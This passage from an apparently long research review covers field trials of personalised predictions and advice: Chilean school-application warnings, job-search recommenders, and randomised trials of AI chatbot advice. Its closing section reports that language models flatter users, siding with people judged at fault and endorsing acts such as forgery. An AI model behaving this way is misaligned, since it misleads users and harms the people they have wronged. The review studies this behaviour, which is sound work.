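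Other trials are closer to MI-GENES. *Polygenic Risk Scores disclosure for cardiovascular prevention* (Russo, Proto and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol of an Italian trial called Personalized HeartCare. In October 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, began recruiting 500 adults who are not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, according to the trial-listing website Syfrah. They will measure how learning a polygenic score affects heart health and risk factors over one year. With more than twice as many people as MI-GENES, the trial should give a better estimate of changes in cholesterol, but one year is too short to compare heart attack rates.

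## Field experiments on predictions and recommendations in school choice and job search

Someone choosing a school or looking for work can act on a prediction the same day, by adding a school to a list or applying for a different kind of job. Researchers can then use government records to see whether the person got a school place or a job, without having to ask. Some of these studies are far larger than the trials of trackers and genetic scores, and two of the largest also measured whether the information changed people's beliefs.

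### Families who stopped looking too early

Chile began assigning pupils to schools through a national website in 2016. Families rank as many schools as they like. When a school has too many applicants, the system gives priority to groups such as siblings of current pupils and holds a lottery for the remaining places. Under this method, called deferred acceptance, families do best by listing the schools they want in order of preference. Economists had concluded from this that families don't need to know their chances of admission.

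Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that families first have to find schools they like. That can take visits, phone calls and conversations with other parents, and at some point families stop searching.

Suppose a family believe their list of schools gives them a 90% chance of a place. Another school would be worth 10 units to them and would admit them half the time. They would need it only in the 10% of cases where the rest of the list fails, so finding it seems to be worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 units. If the search takes 1 unit of effort, they stop looking. But if their list really gives them a 40% chance, finding the extra school is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 units, and they have stopped too early.

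Many Chilean families seem to have made this mistake. In 2020, the education ministry surveyed 48,929 applicants after the deadline but before the results. The most common reason for not adding more schools, given by 35%, was that they expected a place at a school already on their list. Applicants who faced any real risk of getting no place put their chance of a place at 76% on average, when it was actually 44%. Those with almost no chance put theirs at nearly 70%.

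ConsiliumBots, a non-profit founded by Christopher Neilson, a co-author of the study, calculated each family's actual risk of getting no place at any school on its list. It drew a random sample of applications from the previous year or from those already submitted, gave each one a lottery number and ran the assignment. After 500 runs, it could work out how often an applicant with a given priority failed to get into each school, and so how often a particular list would leave the applicant without a place.

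The reference class problem hardly arises here. Because a lottery decides who gets in, two families with the same list and priority have the same chance. The main source of error is that nobody knows before the deadline exactly which schools other families will apply to.

When a family clicked "submit" on a list with a risk above 30%, a pop-up warned them that many families were applying to the same schools and that there were not enough seats. It suggested adding schools, but the family could ignore it and continue.

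### What the warning changed

Every family above the 30% threshold got the warning, so there was no randomised control group. Arteaga and colleagues instead compared families just above the threshold with families just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A family with a 31% risk is almost the same as one with a 29% risk, except that it saw the pop-up, so a sudden change in behaviour at 30% is probably due to the warning.

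The warning led 21.6% of families to add at least one school, a very large effect for a short message. Across 241 trials of similar light-touch government policies, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points.

The warning reduced the risk of getting no place by an average of 3.3 percentage points among everyone who saw it. Only about a fifth of families changed their lists because of it, so the fall for those families was about 15.5 points, more than half of the average risk just below the threshold. Families who were offered a place were as likely as before to accept it, so they don't seem to have added schools they disliked.

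Families who added a school because of the warning also reached schools with higher value added, an estimate of how much a school raises its pupils' test scores. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.20. These schools paid teachers 12% more, but they were also more likely to charge fees, and the average fee rose by about US$9 a month from a base of US$22. The study did not test whether the children learned more.

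Several comparisons suggest that the personal warning mattered, not just the prompt to add schools. In 2016, before the pop-up existed, the ministry sent 1,402 families text messages that encouraged longer lists but gave no information about risk. The messages raised the share of families adding a school by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison with the pop-up's 21.6% is a little unfair, because only about a third of the families who got texts faced any risk, and a text message is easier to ignore than a pop-up at the moment of submission.

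A 2021 trial made a better comparison. Some families received a WhatsApp message about the risk to their own application, while others, with slightly safer lists, received one about the risk to applicants in general. The general message had about half the effect of the personal one. Evidently some families who learn that many applicants miss out assume it won't happen to them.

Warnings also worked on families far above the threshold. In 2020, the organisation sent a WhatsApp warning to 10,000 randomly chosen families whose lists were still risky after earlier messages. By the deadline, 4.4% more of these families than of the control group had added a school, and the risk for those families fell by 30 points. The effect was smaller than the pop-up's, partly because these families had already ignored at least one warning and only about half of them opened the new one.

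Forcing people to make longer lists seems to work less well. Chile requires many applicants to name at least two schools. Among applicants offered a place at their second school, those who had tried to list only one and had to add another were 10 percentage points less likely to enrol than those who had listed two from the start. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but families probably know little about a school they add only to meet the requirement.

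The New Haven, Connecticut, school district tested a similar policy in 2020 with 740 applicants whose lists were risky. They received the warning by email instead of a pop-up, with a link to a simulator that estimated their chances for any list they entered. Near the 50% risk threshold, the warning led 13.8% to add a school and cut their risk by 23 points. The district also emailed a random half of the families with safer lists, inviting them to use the simulator without mentioning risk. This invitation made no difference, though these families had less reason to act.

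### Jobs that people had not considered

Job seekers can also search too narrowly. Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller tested a remedy in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers* (2018; journal issue 2019). They invited about 300 people to search for real jobs in a computer room once a week for twelve weeks. Half used an ordinary search page, while the other half typed in the occupation they wanted and also saw related occupations and the vacancies in each.

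The suggestions raised job interviews by about 44%. According to a case study by What Works Growth, the effects were stronger for people who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for more than about two and a half months. The estimated effect on finding work was slightly negative but not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to show whether the suggestions affected employment. Interviews in unfamiliar occupations may also be less likely to lead to offers.

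Belot, Kircher and Muller then ran a trial that could track whether participants found work. In *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (2022), they added suggestions to a job search website used by a private company that helps unemployed people in the Manchester area. Of the 1,394 people who joined, more than half had a disability and about one in ten had never worked. Those who had worked before had been unemployed for about five years on average.

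For each occupation a person chose, the website suggested up to ten others that people often move into from that occupation or that need similar skills. Participants could also browse 18 occupations that needed no qualifications and had many vacancies.

Among the 800 people who searched on the site at least once, the treatment group was about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have started a job that lasted six months or more. After ten months, 16% of the control group had started such a job. After nine months, the treatment group was also 3 points more likely to have earned a total of £3,415, which is six months' pay for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. In the control group, 8% had reached that sum.

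Both results are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and they become smaller and non-significant when the analysis includes people who never used the search page. The journal version, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), still describes the effects as large, particularly for people who had been unemployed longest. Among those out of work for more than 18 months, the gain in stable jobs after nine months was about 7 points, while people unemployed for less time gained nothing.

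The advice may have done more to shorten job searches than to increase the number of people who found work. By the end of follow-up in January 2021, 19.8% of the whole treatment group and 18.9% of the whole control group had found a stable job, and 15% of each had reached the earnings threshold. Those who found a stable job took 131 days on average in the treatment group and 156 in the control group. Getting a wage three or four weeks sooner is still a benefit, and the advice cost almost nothing per person.

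General advice has done less well. Belot and colleagues describe a German trial in which a brochure of job-search tips, given to more than 10,000 unemployed people, helped only those at risk of long-term unemployment. They also describe a French website that gave advice on many aspects of job hunting but had little or no effect, even though some of the advice was personal. They suspect their own suggestions did better because each one led straight to vacancies.

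### A model that sorted job seekers by their mistakes

The Manchester website gave everyone the same kind of help. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a much larger French trial that tested whether a model could identify which kind each person needed. The researchers worked with France Travail, the public employment service, and in October 2023 recruited 52,465 job seekers through an online survey that asked them to estimate their chance of finding a job within three months.

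The researchers wanted to know who was too optimistic and who was too pessimistic. One person's outcome isn't enough to tell, so they averaged the gap between estimates and outcomes across similar people.

The team had earlier surveys from 2021 to 2023 and knew which respondents had since found work. They used these records to train a model that predicts the gap from a person's stated chance, age, education, occupation, region and unemployment history. They then split the new respondents into 17,073 "pessimists" and 35,392 "optimists", using the cut-off that had best separated the two groups in the earlier data.

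The labels "pessimist" and "optimist" are somewhat misleading. In the control group, pessimists gave themselves a 15.8% chance of finding work within three months, and 18.8% did, so they were nearly right. Optimists expected 59%, but only 31% succeeded. Crépon and colleagues also acknowledge that some pessimists may not underestimate their chances at all, because the model describes groups rather than individuals.

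However, the pessimists searched about two hours a week less than the optimists, expected less benefit from each extra hour, and were willing to accept slightly lower pay. The researchers concluded that the pessimists needed encouragement to search harder and aim higher, rather than a longer list of occupations.

The researchers wrote two messages, which people could choose to read at the end of the survey. One listed four occupations close to the one the person wanted. The other, meant to motivate pessimists, told them that half of job seekers spend at least ten hours a week searching and that more effort would let them focus on better-paid jobs. Pessimists whose minimum acceptable wage was below the median for similar job seekers were also shown that median as a wage to aim for. The researchers randomly offered each pessimist one of these messages or neither. Optimists could receive only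 the list of occupations, because the researchers feared that encouragement would make their expectations even less realistic.

The table shows the results for pessimists. The researchers measured search hours and wage demands in a survey a month later and took the employment results from official records.

| Outcome for pessimists | Control group | Change with occupation list | Change with motivational message |
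|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of search a week | 12.1 | +0.1 | +0.9* |
| Lowest acceptable monthly wage | €2,034 | +0.6% | +1.9%* |
| Found work within 6 months | 27.1% | +1.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Found work within 12 months | 40.7% | +1.8 points | +2.2 points* |
| Permanent contract, among those who found work | 19.9% | −2.1 points | −1.1 points |

\* Statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

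More than a third of the pessimists who were offered a recommendation chose not to see it, but the employment figures include them. The effect on employment among those who read the recommendation was therefore presumably about 50% larger than reported. The figures for search hours and wages exclude those who declined, because the researchers sent the later survey only to people who had accepted a recommendation and to a comparable part of the control group.

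The gains from the motivational message came mostly from people who had been searching less than ten hours a week. They added 1.6 hours, and their chance of finding work within a year rose by 2.9 percentage points. The rise was 0.7 points for those who had already been searching more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Pessimists who had started with low wage demands did not find work significantly more often. Those who did find it were 5.3 points more likely to earn above their original minimum, a result significant only at the 10% level.

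Crépon and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 200 extra jobs among the 6,800 pessimists who were offered it. They apply the 2.9-point gain to all 6,800, although it was estimated only for those who had searched little. The average gain of 2.2 points gives about 150 extra jobs, which is still good value for an automated message.

People with low search effort had gained only 0.2 points after six months, and the 2.9-point gain appeared between then and the end of the year. This timing is odd because a message seen once should have its largest effect soon afterwards. Some people may have held out for better pay at first, but the trial can't confirm this.

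### Behaviour moved, but beliefs hardly did

The follow-up survey found little support for the natural explanation of these results, that the messages corrected mistaken beliefs. Pessimists became hardly any more hopeful about the pay on offer or the value of another hour's searching. The list of occupations didn't noticeably change anyone's view of their chances in those occupations either.

Crépon and colleagues propose two other explanations. The first is attention, since the list of occupations seems to have reminded people of options they already believed in. Among optimists who already thought they had decent chances outside their preferred job, the list increased applications to the suggested occupations by nearly half. It had no effect on optimists who saw few chances elsewhere, although they had the most to learn.

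They think the motivational message works because people compare themselves with others and dislike falling short. Someone who searches for six hours a week and hears that half of job seekers search for at least ten may try to catch up without changing her mind about what searching achieves. The results on hours fit this explanation well, since people already searching for more than ten hours didn't respond.

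The lowest wage people would accept rose by 2.4% among those who saw the median and by 1.6% among those who were already above it and saw no figure. Only the first rise is statistically significant, but the two rises don't differ significantly from each other, so the trial doesn't show that seeing the median had an effect.

Only about 24% of participants gave usable answers to the survey on beliefs, and the researchers accept that they could have missed a small change in beliefs. Still, if they had measured only behaviour, they would have recorded a success and probably credited it to better information.

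The results also cast some doubt on the value of the diagnosis. Pessimists who received the supposedly unsuitable list of occupations gained almost as much employment after a year as those who received the motivational message designed for them. Those given the list nearly doubled their applications to firms that had not advertised a vacancy, but they didn't apply for the suggested jobs. The jobs they found were, if anything, less likely to be permanent. To show that the sorting was useful, the researchers would also have had to send the motivational message to some optimists.

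### More applications without more jobs

Optimists responded to the list of occupations much as the researchers intended. Among those who already used the France Travail website, applications to advertised vacancies rose by 11% and applications to the suggested occupations by 21%. But a year later, optimists who had been offered the list were no more likely to have found a job than optimists who had not been offered it.

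This is a warning for anyone who builds recommenders, because data on clicks and applications are much easier to collect than data on careers. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) shows why neither a person's preferences nor her chances of being hired are a good target alone. In its model, the value of seeing a vacancy depends on both how much she would like the job and how likely she is to get it if she applies.

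Suppose a woman has time to apply for one of three vacancies. The first would be worth 20 units more to her than continuing to search, but she has a 5% chance of getting it. The second would be worth 6 units more, with a 40% chance, and the third 1 unit more, with a 60% chance. The expected values of applying are 1, 2.4 and 0.6 units, so the second is her best choice. A recommender that ranked jobs by how much she would like them would put the first at the top, and one that ranked them by her chance of being hired would put the third at the top.

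Past applications are a better guide, because people consider both things when they apply. But an application shows only that someone thought a job was worth the effort. If each application takes 0.5 units of effort, she would apply for all three jobs, and her record would not show that the second was worth four times as much as the third.

Bied and colleagues tested different rankings in two randomised trials with France Travail. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. In the second, a ranking designed to approximate the best combination did much better on clicks and applications than the original systems, but only slightly better than a ranking based on predicted applications. The researchers designed these trials to compare recommenders, not to measure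 whether recommendations get people into work, and their estimate of the benefit to job seekers depends on their model.

### Holding out for more, and competing for the same jobs

Crépon and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which Steffen Altmann and others gave German job seekers information about reference wages. The job seekers raised the lowest wage they would accept and took longer to return to work.

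Taking longer to find work isn't necessarily a bad decision. Suppose a man receives one offer every two months on average and would accept 80% of them, so he waits about 2.5 months for a job paying €2,100 a month. After learning what others earn, he becomes choosier and would accept only 60%. He now waits about 3.3 months for a job paying €2,180. If his unemployment benefit is €1,200 a month, the delay costs him about €750, which the extra €80 a month repays after nine or ten months. He comes out ahead if he keeps the job for three years but loses money if it ends after six months. In a study that measured only how many people were back in work, both cases would look like failures.

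Crépon and colleagues also expected higher wage demands to delay some people's return to work, but they paired the wage figure with encouragement to search more, which should speed it up. They showed the figure only to people who asked for less than the median, to avoid discouraging the rest. The number of applications stayed the same, but people with low wage demands applied for better-paid vacancies. The re-employment figures show no sign of a delay. The two trials differed in several ways at once, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

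Good advice can become less useful when many people receive it. Suppose a town has ten unfilled jobs in care homes and 100 unemployed people who haven't thought of care work. If ten of them hear about the jobs, all ten might be hired, but if all 100 apply, 90 will have wasted their time. An ordinary trial with a few hundred participants in a large city would show the benefit of telling a few people but not the effect of telling everyone.

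Altmann, Glenny and colleagues designed a trial to detect this, reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2023). They gave unemployed people information about vacancies and recommended occupations on an online dashboard. They randomly varied the share of job seekers who received this advice across regions, then chose recipients at random within each region. In regions where less than half received the advice, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5%.

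In regions where a larger share of people received the advice, recipients harmed each other's chances by applying for similar vacancies, according to an abstract published by UniDistance (2023). The team's summary, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, calls the result "a cautionary tale" about scaling up personal advice. The same could happen if a popular chatbot steered many users towards the same careers.

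Neither the Manchester trial nor the French trial of the two messages varied how many people around each participant received advice. The gains in these trials might therefore shrink if everyone received the same help. Belot and colleagues argue that their advice would still be worthwhile if it only moved jobs from the recently unemployed to people out of work for years, since the recently unemployed tend to find another job quickly.

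Chile's school warnings carry less of this risk. In the places where the average family applied, 42% of seats were still empty after the first round of assignment. Among families who added schools, more than half of the fall in the risk of going unplaced came from schools with spare places, so those gains did not take a seat from another child. The warning also didn't direct families to particular schools, which could easily have created a new queue.

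### What people learned

In Chile, people mainly learned about their position in a market. The predicted risk of getting no place was personal, since it depended on a family's own list, but it mostly reflected how many other families wanted the same seats. The warning didn't change families' first choice or how satisfied they said they would be to get it, so the philosophical objection to deferring to an algorithm about what one wants hardly applies.

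There is also direct evidence that the warning changed beliefs. Just below the threshold, families put their risk of getting no place at 16.5%, when the true average was about 26%. Just above it, families who had seen the warning put their risk at about 20%, and their true risk had fallen to about 23% because some of them had added schools. The gap between perceived and true risk was roughly three points instead of ten. These figures are approximate because they compare survey respondents with all applicants near the threshold. Together with the 2021 trial, in which personal warnings had twice the effect of general ones, they make information the most likely explanation.

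Nearly four in five families who saw the warning did not add a school in response. Some may have had good reason, since 30% of all applicants surveyed said there were no more schools nearby to add.

The Manchester trial is harder to classify. Learning that people with his skills often become delivery drivers tells a former warehouse worker something about the job market and perhaps something about himself. But once a person had accepted suggestions, the website also included them automatically in later searches. In a typical search, people in the treatment group chose 2.2 occupations themselves, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and the website added almost eight. They may have found more jobs because the default search was broader, whether or not they saw themselves differently. The researchers did not measure participants' beliefs.

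The earlier trial with 300 people gives some reason to think that such advice can keep helping people after they stop using the tool. What Works Growth reports that participants also had more success when they searched for jobs elsewhere, without suggestions. That suggests they had learned which occupations to look for, although the trial didn't test how they searched after the twelve weeks.

The French motivational message mostly encouraged its recipients, without telling them what the model had inferred about them. France Travail used a personal prediction to decide what to write, much as a clinic might use genetic scores to decide whom to invite for a discussion about statins. The message presented a wage as pay that the person could aim for given their profile, but this was the median of the lowest wages that other job seekers said they would accept, not a prediction about the recipient.

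No group in the French trial learned its real chance of finding work, not even the optimists, who put theirs at 59% when it was 31%. Chile's results may not apply to them, because overoptimism affects school choice and job search differently. A family that is sure of a place has little reason to look for another school, but a job seeker who overestimates what an hour of searching achieves has more reason to search, and the French optimists did search more than the pessimists. Learning their real chance might lead some optimists to apply more widely and others to give up. A trial could test this by giving a random half of them the true figure, along with an estimate of how much searching an extra ten hours a week would improve it.

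## Trials of personal advice from AI chatbots

France Travail offered its job seekers a few prepared messages. A chatbot writes a new reply to whatever a person tells it, so the same product can advise on a sore knee, a job offer or a failing marriage. In randomised trials, people readily act on such advice, but researchers have found much less evidence that it helps more than a simpler alternative, such as a questionnaire or even a chat about hobbies.

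### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The trial closest to everyday use comes from Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In July 2025, they recruited a sample of adults that broadly matched the UK census. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. A computer then assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

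In eight versions, people discussed a problem from their chosen topic, and the researchers varied the model's instructions in three ways. The instructions either stressed safety or said little about it, asked for either concrete steps or general advice, and either included or left out the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and 16 answers. Each of the eight possible combinations had about 256 people, so the researchers could compare roughly 1,000 people whose chatbot had their personal information with 1,000 whose chatbot did not.

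The ninth group, the control, talked with the chatbot about a hobby or interest. This controls for the brief lift in mood that earlier studies often found after a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot also gave hobby advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the control group does not show what happens without any advice.

A second model screened every reply for possible harm, and GPT-4o wrote a replacement for any it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. Two to three weeks after the conversation, about 95% of participants reported on their wellbeing and whether they had followed the advice.

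### Following advice on serious problems

Of the people with a problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, a gap of 16.1 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). The control figure may be high because hobby advice, such as trying a new board game, is often easy to follow.

When the model had personal information about them, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The model gave about as much advice either way, so the advice was probably more relevant. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect of personal information could be larger for consumer chatbots that remember hundreds of earlier conversations. Instructions that stressed safety or asked for concrete steps made no reliable difference.

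People with very serious problems were only somewhat less likely to follow the advice. Of those who rated their problem's severity as "very high", 62% followed it, the lowest rate for any severity level. The rate was highest for problems of intermediate severity. The researchers also used a model to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, which the researchers take as a sign that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

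The data do not quite support that conclusion. Someone with a serious problem has more to gain from acting, and the best advice may be to see a doctor. People who weighed each suggestion and found most of them sensible would also follow high-stakes advice often, especially since harmful advice was so rare. The trial did not deliberately include poor advice, so it can't distinguish these people from those who simply deferred.

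Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and an exploratory analysis linked flattery by the chatbot to higher rates of following its advice. These are correlations, so they do not show what made people act. For example, someone eager to change may get more praise from a chatbot and also be more likely to do what it suggests.

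### Why the followers felt better

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics including depression, anxiety, sleep, work and mood, into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the gap was small. Some of it probably reflects the pleasure of talking about a hobby rather than harm from discussing a problem, but confirming this would require a group without a chatbot, which the trial lacked.

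Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02 (from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), which is consistent with no difference. People whose chatbot had their personal information felt slightly better at that point than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group. In every version, about 6% to 8% of people moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, so the advice does not seem to have harmed a subgroup without this showing in the averages.

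People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, by 0.11 at follow-up. This difference does not show that the advice worked, because the researchers assigned people to conversations but could not assign them to follow advice. Suppose that 75 of 100 people are ready to make a change in their lives. They would follow almost any sensible advice, and they would feel one point better three weeks later even without it. The other 25 would do nothing and feel the same as before. Followers would then improve by one point more than non-followers, although the advice had no effect.

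The hobby group's results suggest that something like this may have happened. Its advice-followers improved by 0.17 more than its non-followers, a gap at least as large as the one among people with real problems. Perhaps following almost any advice is good for people, or perhaps those who follow advice, or say they did, would have felt better anyway.

Comparing the randomised groups does not resolve this. Discussing a problem raised the share of people who followed advice by 16 percentage points. If following advice did raise wellbeing by 0.11, the group that discussed a problem should have scored about 0.16 × 0.11 = 0.02 higher than the hobby group. The interval for the difference includes both 0.02 and zero. A large average benefit from discussing a problem instead of a hobby is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small benefit from following the advice.

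Nobody checked whether people had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Two to three weeks is too short to judge a career change. Each person had a single conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every day, whose experience researchers study mainly through surveys and chat logs. The model was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has since replaced. A newer model might give better advice or just be more persuasive.

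### A career coach against a questionnaire

People with a career problem are more likely to choose between asking a chatbot and thinking the problem through by themselves than between getting advice and chatting about hobbies. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested the first choice with 517 employed adults, nearly all in the UK or the US.

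The researchers asked everyone to set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed them in. Another first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their career so far, the activities that energised them, their priorities and any upcoming constraints. This group also checked whether each goal was something they wanted to do or only felt they should do. The AI group discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. Two weeks later, everyone rated their progress.

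| Group | Self-rated progress (1 to 7) | How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | Goals unrelated to career |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.02 | 0.75 | 13.2% |
| Written questions | 3.34 | 0.85 | 10.6% |
| AI coach | 3.45 | 2.04 | 40.3% |

The AI group reported more progress than the group without help, with an effect size of 0.33. Its lead over the group with written questions was only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. The written-questions group gained about three-quarters as much as the AI group, although its lead over the group without help was not statistically significant.

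Compared with the written questions, the coach most clearly increased people's feeling of accountability. The AI group agreed more strongly with statements such as that the system would hold them accountable for reaching their goals (effect size 0.43). Schimpf and colleagues argue that this feeling led to more progress. They estimate that the coach raised felt accountability by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, and that each extra point was associated with 0.29 points more progress. Multiplying the two gives an estimated gain of 0.15 points of progress through accountability, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.31.

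This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomised who got the coach, not who felt accountable. A conscientious woman may both feel more accountable and get more done, in which case making her feel more accountable might not increase her progress. The researchers also used the calculation to explain a difference in progress between the AI group and the written-questions group that the trial did not reliably detect. When they applied it to the clearer difference between the AI group and the group without help, the result was not significant.

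The coach did not help people find goals that suited them better. Participants rated how far they were pursuing each goal out of interest or conviction rather than pressure or guilt, and all three groups gave similar ratings. The coach did make the goals much more specific, because it pressed people for dates and measurable results.

Two in five of the AI group's goals were unrelated to work, because the researchers had instructed the coach to respect the user's priorities. That could help someone who realises that her health matters more this month than a promotion. But it also means the groups were rating progress towards different kinds of goals, and two weeks of progress may be easier to see in an exercise routine than in a career.

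Only 323 of the 517 people passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. Of the 84 who left during the first session, 53 were in the written-questions group, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. If the least patient people left, those who stayed in that group may have been unusually diligent, which would make the written questions look better than they are and understate the coach's advantage.

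A longer trial by Soh and others had a less encouraging result for AI. A later analysis of its conversations describes the design (*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, 2026). Over ten days, participants completed career-reflection activities either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in an online journal. The researchers ran the trial first with students and then with a national online sample, and people who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since a student may benefit from doubting law school before paying for it, but a questionnaire about commitment can't distinguish that student from one who has given up on a good plan.

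### A diet chatbot that changed little

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model improves a tool that already reports people's own data back to them. For seven weeks, 81 people recorded their meals in MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, and used a chatbot that summarised their food diaries.

One group received summaries written from fixed templates. For a second group, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, reworded the summaries to vary them. A third group got the reworded summaries and a counselling feature. If someone told the feature that she ate more when stressed, it would restate her problem, offer some comfort, suggest a more positive way of looking at the problem and recommend something to try, such as deep breathing.

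The researchers measured how far each person's diet was from the app's targets for calories, carbohydrates, fat, protein, sodium and sugar. They compared each pair of groups on all six measures, and one of the 18 comparisons was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. Mood did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the counselling feature used the chatbot on more days, but the chatbot also invited them every Friday to try the feature.

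In an earlier test, 20 people had preferred the reworded messages to the templates about 65% of the time. However, the rewording did not noticeably improve people's diets.

Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the diary summaries themselves helped. The counselling feature did not use the food diaries, and some participants found its advice generic or unhelpful. One objected to a message that described snacking as "a way to fuel your body". Li and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might have given better counselling.

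### Conversations with an imagined future self

Some researchers have tried presenting advice as personal experience. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the US to name a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. Participants described their hopes for their lives and supplied a photo and a voice recording.

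For most participants, the system aged their photo by 30 years, cloned their voice and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write memories of a life that followed one of the options. They then talked with this older version of themselves for about seven to ten minutes. Some met one future self, some met one for each option, and some also met a third, whose life followed an option the system had proposed. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

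In the control group, 4 of 37 people changed their choice, compared with 13 of 38 among those who met a future self for each of their two options. When the system added its own option, 8 of 40 people chose it, while only one person in the control group preferred something other than their original two options.

Meeting a single future self seemed to draw people towards the option it represented. After meeting the future self for the option they had listed first, 18.4% of people switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of the control group. For the other option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. Neither effect was significant at the usual 5% level, although the abstract describes both as significant.

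The conversations are poor evidence about how a choice would turn out. Pettigrew's method for major life choices relies on reports from people who have made them, some of whom regret it. The avatar describes a life nobody has lived, which the language model wrote from the participant's own hopes, under instructions to show how each option could turn out well. A person might still find the conversation useful as a reason to think, but the avatar's happiness is almost no evidence that she would be happy.

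The experiment also can't show that people made better choices, because it measured their preferences immediately afterwards, not what they went on to do. Those who had switched reported weaker intentions to follow through. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their inner conflict eased or their sense of control over their lives grew. The control group received no suggested third option, so suggesting one in a single line of text might have worked as well as the avatar, much as a list of related occupations helped some job seekers.

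Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a careers service with partner employers could create vivid future selves only for the careers it wanted to promote. They recommend showing a future self for every option by default and telling users plainly that the conversations are not predictions.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots often tell people they did the right thing. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

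One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster in the sample to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In another test, the models endorsed 47% of statements that described potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The team then studied the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in a live chat with a model set up to respond in one of these two ways.

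People who received the flattering response were more certain that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% (about one point on a seven-point scale) in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

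The experiments had no neutral group, so these figures compare flattery with criticism. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people less certain rather than flattery making them more certain. By the forum's standard, people in the imagined conflicts were right to be less certain. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was right, and a person whose brother had treated her badly might have had good reason to be sure of herself.

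The participants rated flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. A company that trains its model on user ratings could therefore unintentionally make it more flattering. Some participants described flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the source as objective. This fits Osler's worry that users treat a chatbot as an impartial machine even when it is only agreeing with them.

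In Stanford's (2026) account of the study, senior author Dan Jurafsky says users know that models flatter them. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI seems to offer little protection. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. The researchers did not test warning people that a particular reply was flattering, which might work better.

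A survey of users' wellbeing could easily miss this harm, because a user who feels vindicated may feel fine while the person waiting for an apology does not. The researchers did not question the other person. They also measured intentions soon after a single exchange, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts or how many apologies it prevents. Other experiments have tested whether chatbots can change how people describe their own character.

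### Judging advice without help

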